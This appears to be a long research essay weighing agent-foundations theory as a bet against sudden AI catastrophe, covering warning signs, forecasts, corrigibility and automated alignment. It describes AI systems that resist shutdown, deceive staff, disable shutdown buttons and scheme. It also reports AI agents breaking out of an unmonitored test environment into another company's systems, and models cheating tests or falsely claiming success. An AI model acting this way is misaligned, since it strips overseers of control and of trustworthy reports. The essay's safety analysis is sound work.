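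A model can sometimes go unnoticed without hiding what it does. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an OpenAI employee says that the company carefully monitors its agents on its coding platform, but that models under evaluation run on a separate system without monitoring by default. The agents worked through a weekend, and Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. Better monitoring would fix much of this, but not when incidents unfold faster than people can decide how to respond.

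People may also see a warning and fail to act on it. In 1973 Israeli intelligence watched Egyptian and Syrian forces gather at the border and still judged war unlikely. The Hugging Face break-in also had precedents. The employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside OpenAI "for a while", and Anthropic disclosed in April that one of its models had gained unauthorised access during internal use. State laws in California and New York would not have required OpenAI to disclose the break-in, because they cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

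Even a public warning can be ambiguous. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem, and only later understood that the models had used misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Muncaster reported in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (2026) that by late August OpenAI was calling it a warning shot. A month later, in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) complained that safety fears had "completely hijacked" the public debate, as seems to happen about once a year.

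A catastrophe with no warning signs at all looks unlikely, since there have been some already. It is more plausible that the warnings will be too vague, too late or too disputed to trigger a response. Such warnings may be no more useful for an automatic shutdown than no warning at all, but people can start strengthening a power grid on a general suspicion.

### How far to trust the numbers

Short-run questions offer some check on forecasters' judgement. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 2022 tournament, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year. But participants' accuracy on short-run questions was not clearly related to their views on extinction, so the scores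 could not settle the dispute over extinction risk.

More recent forecasts also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and AI experts both expected too little progress, superforecasters most of all. The leaders of AI companies expected slightly too much, but were closer than most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median predicted date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

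These misses are a reason to plan for less time than the median expert expects. But they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be, because a single unexpected acceleration explains many of them. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace in their own 2025 scenario, a figure later revised to about 75%. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, which fits the view that society changes more slowly than AI does.

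None of this tests whether anyone's estimate of the likelihood of catastrophe is accurate. Expert judgement can show which assumptions people disagree about and what those closest to the technology find plausible, but it cannot show how often something happens when it has never happened. Selection bias adds to the uncertainty, because people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to study its dangers.

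As a rough calculation, multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38% by a 10% chance of no usable warning gives about 0.04%. Using the AI specialists' 3% and a 50% chance of no usable warning gives 1.5%, about 40 times more. The 10% and 50% are only illustrations, and the tournament's figures are forecasts of extinction by 2100 made before ChatGPT existed. A bet that looks worthwhile at 0.04% can go ahead without settling the argument about warnings, but one that needs 1.5% depends heavily on the chance of no usable warning, which none of these panels estimated.

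## Theorems: what agent-foundations research has established

The value of agent foundations as a bet against continuous AI progress depends on how likely a sharp break is and on whether real AI systems are the kind of agents its theorems describe.

### The sharp left turn

The best-known argument for expecting a break is the "sharp left turn", as Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), called it. Nate Soares of MIRI argues that an AI's abilities will at some point extend far beyond its training while its alignment, meaning its pursuit of the goals its developers intended, will not. The steps are roughly these:

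1. Very different training tasks teach an AI many of the same lessons about how to reason accurately and make plans that work. With enough training, it tends to fall into general competence like a ball rolling into a well.
2. This competence eventually reaches fields the AI never practised, such as bioengineering. Humans reached the Moon in the same way, without evolving for rocketry.
3. Nothing comparable pulls the AI's goals towards what its developers want, because it can be equally competent in pursuit of almost any goal.
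4. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid shutdown. Trained habits such as accepting shutdown get in the way of the goal, and a more capable AI is better at getting round them.
5. The abilities therefore survive the jump and the good behaviour does not.

Soares imagines a company that trains AIs in video games to follow instructions, to let certain characters remove them from the game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and the staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then one system makes a jump in capability and starts to resist shutdown, deceiving the staff when that helps. The real example behind the story is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and this gave them hunger and a sex drive. When their descendants became clever enough to understand reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms.

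By this account, good behaviour in today's models is hardly evidence against the danger. Soares admits that this is inconvenient and that sceptics will probably remain sceptical until it is too late. Soares also names some things that could change the forecast, including a better technical understanding of intelligence and impressive new abilities that arrive without a sharp turn. Models have gained many abilities since 2022 without an obvious collapse of the kind Soares describes. This counts somewhat against the argument, though a believer can always say the jump is still to come.

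The main objection is that the human leap had a cause that AI training lacks. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) points out that what other animals learn during their lives is lost when they die, so only slow genetic change accumulates across generations. Humans began to pass on what they learned through culture. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of that learning, it would accumulate knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as evolution did. Humanity leapt ahead because nearly all of this learning had previously been lost. AI training has no comparable loss to eliminate, because developers already put most of their computing power into training a few large models.

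Pope still thinks progress could become very fast if AI speeds up AI research or gathers its own training data. But developers can experiment with both, and Pope expects today's alignment methods to keep working through them. In support, Pope compares eight alignment methods with eleven recent advances in capability and expects no catastrophic clash in any of the 88 pairs. For example, training a model on human feedback should still work after researchers find a better formula for choosing the model's size. This is good evidence about improvements that people make one at a time and understand, but weaker evidence about a period in which AI systems do much of the research. METR's estimates of accelerating progress point toward such a period.

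In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor analogy but is still mostly pessimistic. He imagines a designer who gives humans sensible drives, such as a liking for sugar, and tests them in the Africa of 100,000 years ago. When the designer returns today, people have the same drives but have invented options the designer never considered, such as ice cream, birth control and video games. An AI that can generate ideas, discard the bad ones and build on the rest would also keep putting itself in situations that its training never covered.

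Optimists reply that knowing what people want is easier than bringing it about. Someone who doesn't know how to make a plague can still object to one, so an AI could learn human preferences about things that nobody can do yet. Byrnes accepts that this helps if the AI's wish to obey is robust, but doubts that the wish would survive repeated changes in how the AI understands the world. Close supervision would help a lot, because people could clarify what they want after each discovery. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far AI systems will get on their own before anyone checks.

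Agent foundations adds little if Pope is right that engineers can keep adapting the methods they have. Soares thinks a method needs some reason to work at any level of ability. In a follow-up, Soares judged other research plans by this standard and found that most of them assume the problem won't arise. For instance, tools for reading a model's internal concepts might fail just as the model starts inventing its own. Soares had a higher opinion of research like that of Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, which tackles basic confusions about minds, although it might take a century at the previous decade's pace. But Soares calls the search for provable safety guarantees "silly". The theorems are meant to give engineers an understanding they can work from, as thermodynamics does for people who build engines.

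### Agents inside their world

The standard theory of rational agents puts the agent outside the world it acts on. The clearest example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computer program that might be producing its observations and gives each a weight of 2^−length, so a program ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. It discards the programs that its observations contradict and picks the action with the highest expected reward under those that remain. No computer could run AIXI, but it precisely defines ideal learning and planning.

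In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare such an agent to someone playing a video game. The player affects the game only through the controller, can hold the whole game in mind and never has to think about their own brain. A real AI is part of the world it is trying to change. It is smaller than that world, is made of the same kind of parts and can alter itself. Embedded agency is the problem of finding a theory for agents like this.

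They can get even a trivial choice wrong. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code, and it decides by searching for proofs about what would happen if it took each note. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If P has a proof, then an agent that searches for long enough will find it and take the $5. The first half of P is then true. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent never takes the $10. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent can work this out. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, now applies. In symbols, with □P for "P is provable":

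□(□P → P) → □P

In words, anyone who can prove that a proof of P would make P true can also prove P. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5. Thinking longer doesn't help, because a longer search makes the agent more certain to find the bad proof. Demski and Garrabrant list among the major open problems what it means for an agent to ask "what would happen if I did the other thing?" when it can prove that it won't.

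Embedded agents also lose some of the guarantees that hold for AIXI. A reasoner who assigns weights to several hypotheses and updates them by Bayes' rule will never predict much worse than the best hypothesis. If that hypothesis started with a weight of 1/1,024, the total shortfall is at most 10 bits, even if every hypothesis is false. But the existing proofs that AIXI also *acts* well assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses. An agent much smaller than its world generally can't store a complete description of it, so it doesn't meet this assumption.

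One partial success concerns agents that reason about each other. If two agents each simulate the other, the simulations never end. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano avoided this problem in 2015 with "reflective oracles", imaginary devices that answer questions about what agents will do, including agents that consult the same oracle. When any definite answer would create a contradiction, the oracle answers at random, much as good rock-paper-scissors players choose their moves. The agents can then treat one another as ordinary parts of the world, but they still need unlimited computing power.

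Basic questions remained unsettled in 2025. The most obvious way to put AIXI inside its world is to have it predict its own actions by the same rules it uses for everything else. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people usually assumed that this would fail, but nobody had proved it or analysed the approach in detail. It is hard to guarantee anything useful about the actions, so the paper considers the worst case, as if an adversary had chosen them.

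### Uncertainty about logic

Ordinary probability theory cannot represent uncertainty about a fact that someone could work out but has not worked out yet. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, for example, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, and probability theory requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of a consequence as of its premises. An ideal reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Any real agent is uncertain about vast numbers of such facts, including what its own program will do next.

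*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means 70% confidence. A slow process of deduction publishes new theorems day by day, and traders try to profit from mispriced shares. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader that runs in a reasonable amount of time (polynomial time) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

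Suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. After that, each new share earns a certain 50 cents, so the profit grows without limit and the reasoner is not a logical inductor. Traders can also profit from inconsistent prices on statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "A or B" has a proof but neither A nor B does. A trader who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents spends $5. Once the proof of "A or B" appears, at least ten of the shares must be worth $1 each, for a gain of at least $5.

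The main theorem is that a program can meet this standard for any such process of deduction. The program finds prices at which a given trader would neither buy nor sell, then does the same for a "supertrader" that combines more traders each day. For such prices to exist, traders must change their orders only gradually as prices change. Otherwise no price would work for the statement "I am true if and only if my price is below 50 cents", which is worth buying at any price below 50 cents and worth selling at any other. With gradual orders, the trader does nothing at some price between those where it buys and those where it sells.

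Several results follow from this criterion. A logical inductor's beliefs must eventually settle, because if a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. If nobody can efficiently predict distant digits of π, the inductor learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%. It learns to recognise a pattern of true statements long before it could prove each of them. Its beliefs about its own current beliefs also become accurate, without the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

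The gap is mostly about time, because nearly all of these guarantees concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". They also prove that changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether a reasoner qualifies as a logical inductor. A logical inductor could therefore believe nonsense for its first billion days, which is a serious weakness in a safety guarantee. It also doesn't make decisions or choose what to think about. The theorem establishes that good reasoning under logical uncertainty is a coherent idea that a program can achieve in principle, but it gives no assurance about what any particular AI will believe on any given day.

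### Trust in a successor

An AI that improves itself or builds a better AI has to trust the result without knowing everything it will do, because if it could predict every move, it would have little need for the successor.

Suppose an AI takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe, using a fixed set of axioms. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The difficulty, known as the Löbian obstacle, takes three steps:

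1. To approve the successor's actions in advance, the AI must know that whatever the successor proves is true. So it has to prove □P → P for every statement P.
2. By Löb's theorem, an AI that can prove □P → P can also prove P.
3. The AI can therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

An AI could give its successor this kind of blanket trust only if its own axioms were inconsistent, which would make its proofs worthless. A consistent AI can trust a successor that uses weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before, which defeats the purpose of self-improvement.

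Trust without proof has a problem too, the procrastination paradox. Suppose an AI must press a button once, on any day. If each day it trusts its future self to press the button tomorrow, it will never press it. Demski and Garrabrant report some models that avoid both problems, but only for limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough result instead of the best one.

Logical induction is another partial solution. A logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, and it can do so consistently because the trust rests on probabilities learned over time rather than on a proof. But the result covers only a reasoner's own later beliefs. It doesn't cover a successor with a different design, which might have true beliefs and use them to pursue the wrong goals.

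### Accepting correction

A corrigible AI lets people change it or shut it down, or even helps them do so, although its goals give it a reason to resist. Suppose an AI will get 100 points for finishing its task and none if people shut it down first, and it thinks there is a 10% chance that they will. Leaving the shutdown button alone earns it 90 points on average and disabling the button earns it 100, so it has a reason to disable the button even without malice or a survival instinct. If the designers instead award 200 points for shutdown, the AI will try to get someone to press the button.

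A proposal called utility indifference tries to balance the two. Let N be the AI's score for its task and S its score for shutting down properly. If nobody presses the button, the AI gets N. If someone does, it gets S plus a top-up, which the designers calculate for each plan as:

top-up = (expected N if nobody presses) − (expected S if someone presses)

When the AI averages over the two cases, S cancels out, and the value of any plan is the expected N if nobody presses the button. In the example, leaving the button alone and disabling it are both worth 100 points, so the AI has no reason to interfere with it.

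Unfortunately, this also means the AI plans as if nobody will ever press the button. If maintaining the button would lose it even one point, it will let the button break. If it builds other AIs to help with the task, it has no reason to make them obey the button. It can even gain by influencing when people press it. Suppose the task is equally likely to earn 100 points or nothing, so the average is 50. If the AI arranges for someone to press the button whenever the task is failing, the task succeeds whenever nobody presses the button, so the AI values the plan at 100.

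Soares and three colleagues analysed proposals of this sort in *Corrigibility* (2015). They wanted an AI that would shut down on request, would neither prevent nor provoke the request, and would pass this behaviour on to anything it built. None of the proposals demonstrably met all these conditions, and Demski and Garrabrant listed corrigibility as an open problem four years later.

Theory has done better on some related problems. An AI that seeks reward from a button has a reason to seize the button. Daniel Dewey suggested in 2011 that an AI should instead judge each plan's predicted outcome by the AI's current standard of value. A plan to tamper with that standard then scores badly, because the AI judges it by the original standard. Demski and Garrabrant find it striking that this change makes the problem vanish when so many other fixes fail. But someone still has to specify the standard,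 and an AI that learns it from people might find it easier to change what people want than to provide it.

Another result limits the harm a flawed standard can do. The plan with the highest score may be the most overestimated, so a "quantiliser" chooses at random from the top-scoring fraction, f, of a set of plans that people trust on average. If the average overestimate across the whole set is c, the average among the chosen plans is at most c/f, since at worst all of the error lies in that top fraction. If c is 0.1 points, the limit is 1 point when choosing from the top 10% and 10 points when choosing from the top 1%. The bound holds however clever the AI is. But it requires a trusted set of plans and an estimate of their average error, and nobody knows where to get these for plans that no human has tried. A quantiliser also has no reason to build successors that are quantilisers.

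### From theorems to trained networks

A theorem holds at any level of capability if its assumptions are true. For example, the Löbian obstacle would affect a superintelligence that trusted only what it could prove from fixed axioms, just as surely as it would affect a simple program.

But no theorem described here shows that a trained neural network satisfies its assumptions. Training adjusts an enormous collection of numbers until the network's outputs score well. Nobody writes down a list of axioms for it or a formula for what it values, and it might not contain anything that plays either role. A computer can check that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe a network. (Proofs about ordinary software are in a better position, because the program's code is itself the object of the proof.)

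Failures in simple cases probably carry over to real systems better than successes do. If utility indifference fails for an idealised AI with one task and one button, there is little reason to rely on it in a more complicated one. But not all failures carry over. People take the $10 over the $5 without difficulty, so the mistake of taking the $5 may be limited to agents that reason in certain ways, though Demski and Garrabrant expect similar mistakes in agents that don't rely on proofs.

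A long dispute under *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) concerns the gap between theorems and neural networks. Alex Altair, who leads the research group Dovetail, argues that the field is not quite mathematics or science, because it studies something in the real world almost entirely by mathematical means. Altair can't think of an experiment that would help, because powerful agents don't exist yet and current models don't display the behaviour in question. Altair compares the field to computer science, where Alan Turing worked out what computers could do before anyone had built a modern one.

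An anonymous critic who does not work in AI safety replied to the original post. The critic argued that most elegant mathematics never applies to anything, that people forget this because they hear only about the exceptions, and that computation may be an unusually neat subject. A theory of agents, the critic added, should be able to explain something about humans, or about the AI models that anyone can now test cheaply. If it can't, the critic saw little reason to expect it to fit the first dangerous AI. The critic also quoted Soares's own prediction that early artificial minds will be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal.

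Others defended theory. One commenter listed ideas that began with pure thought, including relativity and information theory, and noted that most experiments are forgotten too. Altair answered that doing no experiments is different from ignoring reality, and described constantly worrying about whether the assumptions were realistic. But more than three years of work had not yet produced a theory that made claims strong enough to test.

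The critic's argument about current models seems stronger. The claim that these models show nothing relevant was already doubtful in 2025, and it is harder to defend now that OpenAI's agents have broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Turing's example also supports Altair's case less than it appears to. Two commenters pointed out that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics, not to build better computers. People became confident in the resulting theory because several independent definitions of computation turned out to be equivalent. Researchers have no comparable agreement about what an agent is.

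Some work addresses the gap directly. Altair's *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023) starts from the idea that optimisation steers a system into a small subset of its possible states. A process that takes a system from 1,024 possible states to 4 has narrowed the possibilities 256-fold. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also narrows its possible positions, so a useful definition has to distinguish the ball from an agent that models its surroundings and chooses what to do. Altair wants to prove that anything that optimises successfully across many different worlds must be more like the agent than the ball. He also wants to find out how to examine a machine-learning system and tell whether it contains an optimiser or an agent.

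An answer would help with warning as well as continuity, because people could look for dangerous goals inside a model that behaves perfectly in every test. John Wentworth's work on "natural abstractions" might help too. He conjectures that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so very different minds would arrive at similar ones. If so, people might be able to find a familiar concept inside an AI that thinks very differently from us and make the AI pursue it. Soares thinks success would solve a big part of the problem, but he doubts the conjecture.

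In at least one small case, a researcher has used theory to predict how existing models behave. In the discussion of Altair's post, Cole Wyeth reported having predicted that language models would do reasonably well, without extra training, at predicting sequences drawn from the same kind of universal distribution that AIXI uses, and they apparently do. Wyeth called the connection very loose, and it concerns how models learn, not their goals. The field still has no evidence that a theory of goals or corrigibility describes a real network, and such evidence would be much more useful.

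## Arguments and track record: whether the theory could be used in time

A theory of agents that did fit real networks would still have to reach the people building them before a catastrophe. Supporters of agent foundations have suggested four ways this could happen, and each has its own dependencies:

| Route | What it needs |
| --- | --- |
| Researchers finish the theory and a developer uses it | A finished theory before the leap, and a developer who prefers it to easier methods |
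| A long pause gives researchers time to finish | Governments that can halt AI development, or a stall in progress |
| AI takes over a half-finished theory | AI that is able to finish it, reliable enough to trust and not yet dangerous |
| The theory helps people judge alignment research written by AI | AI-written research that stays close enough to familiar concepts for people to follow |

### MIRI's change of course

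MIRI made the longest attempt to finish a theory in advance. According to its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI concentrated on agent foundations from 2013 and moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy research in 2017. By December 2020, its leaders considered the engineering-heavy work largely a failure. They kept supporting agent foundations on a smaller scale, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some staff had expected. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years.

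In June 2024 MIRI announced that its agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored the team but had become "increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results" in the time available. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, before deciding to part ways.

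It is a bad sign when the people who started a research programme lose hope in it. But their stated reason was lack of time, which counts against finishing the theory by hand but leaves open whether an unfinished one could be useful. A MIRI staff member, replying to readers of the newsletter, still considered the field's existence a net benefit.

A finished theory would also need someone to use it. Abram Demski, one of the researchers who left MIRI, recalls in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) a general idea there that something would happen if the team made a good enough discovery, but it was never clear to Demski what. Some of the work was secret, and Demski thinks this slowed it down by cutting it off from outside feedback.

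MIRI now campaigns for an international halt to the development of AI smarter than humans. Some readers of the newsletter were puzzled that MIRI would part with theorists who might use the time a halt would give them. One argued that the goal should be to maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of useful discoveries, which makes a year's delay worthless if nobody discovers anything.

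There is a reasonable case for waiting if the pause will be long and secure, since anyone who unexpectedly gains 20 years can start a 20-year project then. A commenter on MIRI's strategy update argued that the field of mind uploading, another distant technology, could be built from scratch during an indefinite pause but would need to exist beforehand to make use of a short or fragile one. The same reasoning favours keeping a small group of agent-foundations researchers employed, though not necessarily expanding it.

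The field survived without much money. The Agent Foundations Field Network, which several former MIRI researchers hoped would support them, received only relatively small grants. Demski went on studying how an AI could trust its successors. Shallow Review, an online survey of AI safety research, lists four papers on that problem and ten on agent foundations in general.

### A donor's worst cases

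Some donors fund this kind of research because it might matter in tail scenarios. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a 2024 post by a staff member of the training programme MATS, explains a $25,000 grant to PIBBSS, which helps experienced academics from other fields move into AI safety. Much of the research PIBBSS supports is "blue sky" work with a low chance of success. The donor thinks it might be critical if early AI systems prove unable to do alignment research, if sharp left turns or explosive progress are likelier than they seem, or if AGI takes longer than expected.

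The donor wouldn't want the whole field to work this way. AI companies and MATS already support a lot of applied research, so PIBBSS fills a gap. The donor also admits not really knowing how to evaluate such speculative work and prefers to leave that to experts.

Nora Ammann, one of those experts, co-founded PIBBSS and led it until June 2024, but was not entirely happy with its research output after two years. Ammann had seen many intriguing theories fail to produce anything useful because no experiments guided them. PIBBSS has since looked for theoretical work that can make testable predictions about real systems.

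Another commenter argued that better theory might not change what AI companies do. All the prominent approaches to alignment rely on gradual progress because it makes the task much easier, so companies will probably press ahead with those approaches whatever the theorists find. Humanity is probably fine without the theory if progress stays gradual, and nobody will have used the theory if there is a sudden leap. The commenter saw two unlikely exceptions. Researchers could find evidence of a coming leap strong enough to make companies change their plans, or theorists could invent a method so good that companies would prefer it even if progress stayed gradual.

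The donor replied that agent foundations seems most useful in two kinds of world. In one, AI progress stalls and people have time to design a highly reliable agent. In the other, developers build AIs that can do alignment research, and someone imposes a moratorium on superintelligence. The AIs then work on the remaining problems, and the theory helps people check the results. The commenter found the second scenario the most persuasive argument for the field.

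Neither world contains a sudden catastrophe. The donor was unsure what research would help most if AI leapt ahead quickly, and wondered whether people should just do the same things faster. So this grant works better as insurance against being wrong about how much time is left than as a bet on an AI leap without warning.

### Half-finished theories

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI alignment, argued in April 2025 that short timelines do not devalue long-horizon research, because AI systems could finish what humans start. Once AI systems can do alignment research, someone will have to decide what they should work on. Even an incomplete research agenda would let people ask for something specific and rely less on the AI's own judgement about what matters. Research that would take humans decades to make practical could therefore be worth starting now, even if the AI that finishes it arrives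 within months.

A critic replied that short timelines still make such research less useful, probably by a factor of ten. A half-written paper on decision theory is better than nothing, but working on it takes time away from monitoring current models, interpreting them or improving policy. If the theory is wrong, handing it to AI researchers might entrench the mistake. The critic also suspected motivated reasoning, since theorists have an obvious interest in finding a reason their work still matters.

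The critic's factor of ten is a guess, but it would be enough to reverse the conclusion. In the earlier illustration, the tail field was worth joining only if it had fewer than 50 people. Dividing its value by ten lowers that threshold to five, and agent foundations has more people than that, even by a conservative count.

Theorists who are much better at theory than at anything else give up less by working on it. Several people inside and outside MIRI advised Demski to continue with roughly the same research. This helps justify keeping existing specialists in the field, but it is a weaker reason for a talented newcomer to join.

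Nesov and the critic could both be right. Nesov gives a reason to think unfinished theory has some value, and the critic disputes how much. Its value depends on how much a partial theory improves the instructions people give to AI researchers, which nobody has measured.

### When proofs become cheap

In March 2026, someone asked in the forum thread *AI for Agent Foundations etc.?* how useful current AIs were for agent foundations. One person answered that they were still mostly a better search engine. That answer was soon out of date. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described an AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem connected to the limits of quantum computing, which the proof checker Lean accepted. The Navier–Stokes solution followed in September.

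This improves the prospects for handing theory to AI, at least where the theory consists of well-posed problems, but much of agent foundations doesn't. In the 2026 discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a commenter said that many of the field's problems are either ill-defined or too hard, and a working mathematician agreed. The choice between $5 and $10 is an example. Before anyone can prove a theorem about an action the agent provably won't take, they have to decide what properties a good answer should have, which takes philosophical progress.

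A correct proof can be useless if it relies on a bad definition. The algebra behind utility indifference is sound, for example, but indifference was the wrong property to ask for, so a faster prover would not have made the result useful.

AI can also suggest definitions and problems. One participant in the discussion had Claude and GPT generate more than 100 pages of open problems while preparing a survey of AI safety for mathematicians. But someone still has to pick the ones that matter, and a former researcher in the field doubted that it is feasible to point newcomers to the right parts of the problem.

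Understanding also lags behind proof. In *LLMs in math 2026*, the mathematician Aaron Pixton wrote in August 2026 that AI had begun, on balance, to improve Pixton's own understanding of mathematics, but that the effect was still relatively small. A safety theorem that nobody understands might be hard to apply even if it is true, because engineers need to know which assumptions their system has to satisfy.

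Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, is a large bet on combining theory with automated research. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, was chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute. It describes a portfolio of theoretical and experimental bets, "all of which could fail", and hopes that any success would give people more confidence before they train a superintelligence. It wants $100–150 million to start and 40 to 80 staff within two years. Agent foundations is only a small part of the portfolio, which also covers how neural networks learn and how people can supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge without help.

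Resolution hopes to prove that certain training methods would make unsafe behaviour tolerably rare given enough training time and data, under assumptions that real training may not satisfy. It does not plan to prove that a neural network is safe. It also wants to use theory to filter the ideas of automated researchers, which can produce far more than people can examine. An idea that has to pass both mathematical analysis and an experiment is less likely to be a false success. Irving and colleagues suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and say that AI does not yet have the judgement of the best human researchers.

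They think no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies build frontier models, and that doing so within two or three years is an immense challenge. They stay outside the companies partly so they can raise the alarm if they find only obstacles. That suggests another use for theory, because a convincing proof that a popular safety method cannot work might persuade a government to stop a project. Such a proof would not require a complete theory, though officials would have to be willing to act on a mathematical argument.

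Others are also betting on definitions. The founders of the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) come from cryptography and other fields, have experience turning vague ideas into precise definitions, and want to do the same for AI safety. The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded Altair's group, Dovetail (2026), to run a ten-week fellowship for roughly four to six people. Much of their work is finding useful formal definitions before proving anything. The research involves no machine learning, although Dovetail says the resulting theorems should apply to machine-learning systems.

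A full-time fellow at Dovetail earns about £12,000 over the ten-week fellowship, so six would cost about £72,000 in pay. At that price, the bet does not need a high chance of success to be worthwhile. But newcomers take about six weeks to see how the concepts relate to the research problems, and Dovetail says big results seem to take longer than ten weeks. The fellowship is therefore mostly a way to train people, who would be useful during a pause or to judge theory written by AI.

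### Trusting the AI that finishes the theory

One great advantage of giving mathematics to an untrustworthy AI is that a proof checker such as Lean examines each step, so it doesn't matter whether the AI is honest. Most other alignment research can't be checked this way.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan that does without the theory, in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe. The first AI must not be secretly working against its developers, and each successor must be only slightly more capable than its predecessor, so that the predecessor can still do the research needed to align it. If each handover from one generation to the next had an independent 95% chance of being sound, the chance that ten in a row were all sound would be only about 60%.

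They argue that the plan could fail even if no AI is scheming. Training rewards research that looks right to human reviewers, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can catch many such errors today, but this may become harder as the research gets more difficult.

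Several weak results can also look like one strong result. Suppose ten papers each halve the odds that a new model is scheming. If they are independent, together they cut the odds about 1,000-fold, but if all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption about how models work, they may not reduce the odds at all. A mistaken definition shared by several agent foundations results could cause this problem even though every proof would pass Lean's checks.

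Automated alignment research is effective on some problems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI systems that found ways to reduce failures measurable with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools. But the study covered only ten kinds of failure, and according to the paper, the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Most of the unfinished work in agent foundations is research of this kind.

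The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that the greatest difficulty lies in research that neither experiments nor formal methods can check well. A commenter explained in the discussion that definitions are especially awkward because people can usually check an AI's suggestion that a theory is missing an important concept, but not its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that other sciences face similar problems and that companies have a strong incentive to solve them, provided the AI is not deliberately withholding ideas. This is a fair answer for honest AI, but it again assumes that the AI can be trusted.

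In ordinary science, people can correct many mistakes through experience, but a mistake about a superintelligence might leave no one able to correct it. Griffin (2026) suggests in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that alignment may be harder to automate for this reason. AI can learn to make models more capable by trial and error, but some alignment methods are unsafe to test that way.

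Handing over the theory also requires a period in which AI can do first-rate conceptual research but cannot yet take over. Carlsmith expects that any AI capable of causing a loss of control could also do alignment research as well as the best humans. One commenter disagreed, arguing that a million fast-thinking AIs with Stalin's abilities would probably be better at seizing power than at research. Even if Carlsmith is right, a safe period is not guaranteed, because AI could gain both abilities at once. A half-finished theory would then go to a system that was already dangerous. The proofs could be checked, but people would have to judge the definitions themselves, possibly within weeks.

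This makes human understanding the more promising use of the theory in a fast-moving crisis. How much it would help depends on how quickly people lose the ability to judge ideas more advanced than their own, and researchers can begin to measure that now. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use AI to hide errors in research papers while another team tries to find them with AI assistance. If people trained in agent foundations caught more false assumptions in AI-written theory than equally able mathematicians without that training, that would be the field's first direct evidence that unfinished theory is useful. But the test would use errors that today's AI can invent, which may be easier to find than those of a much more capable system.

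## Physical and mathematical limits: hardening systems against a far more capable attacker

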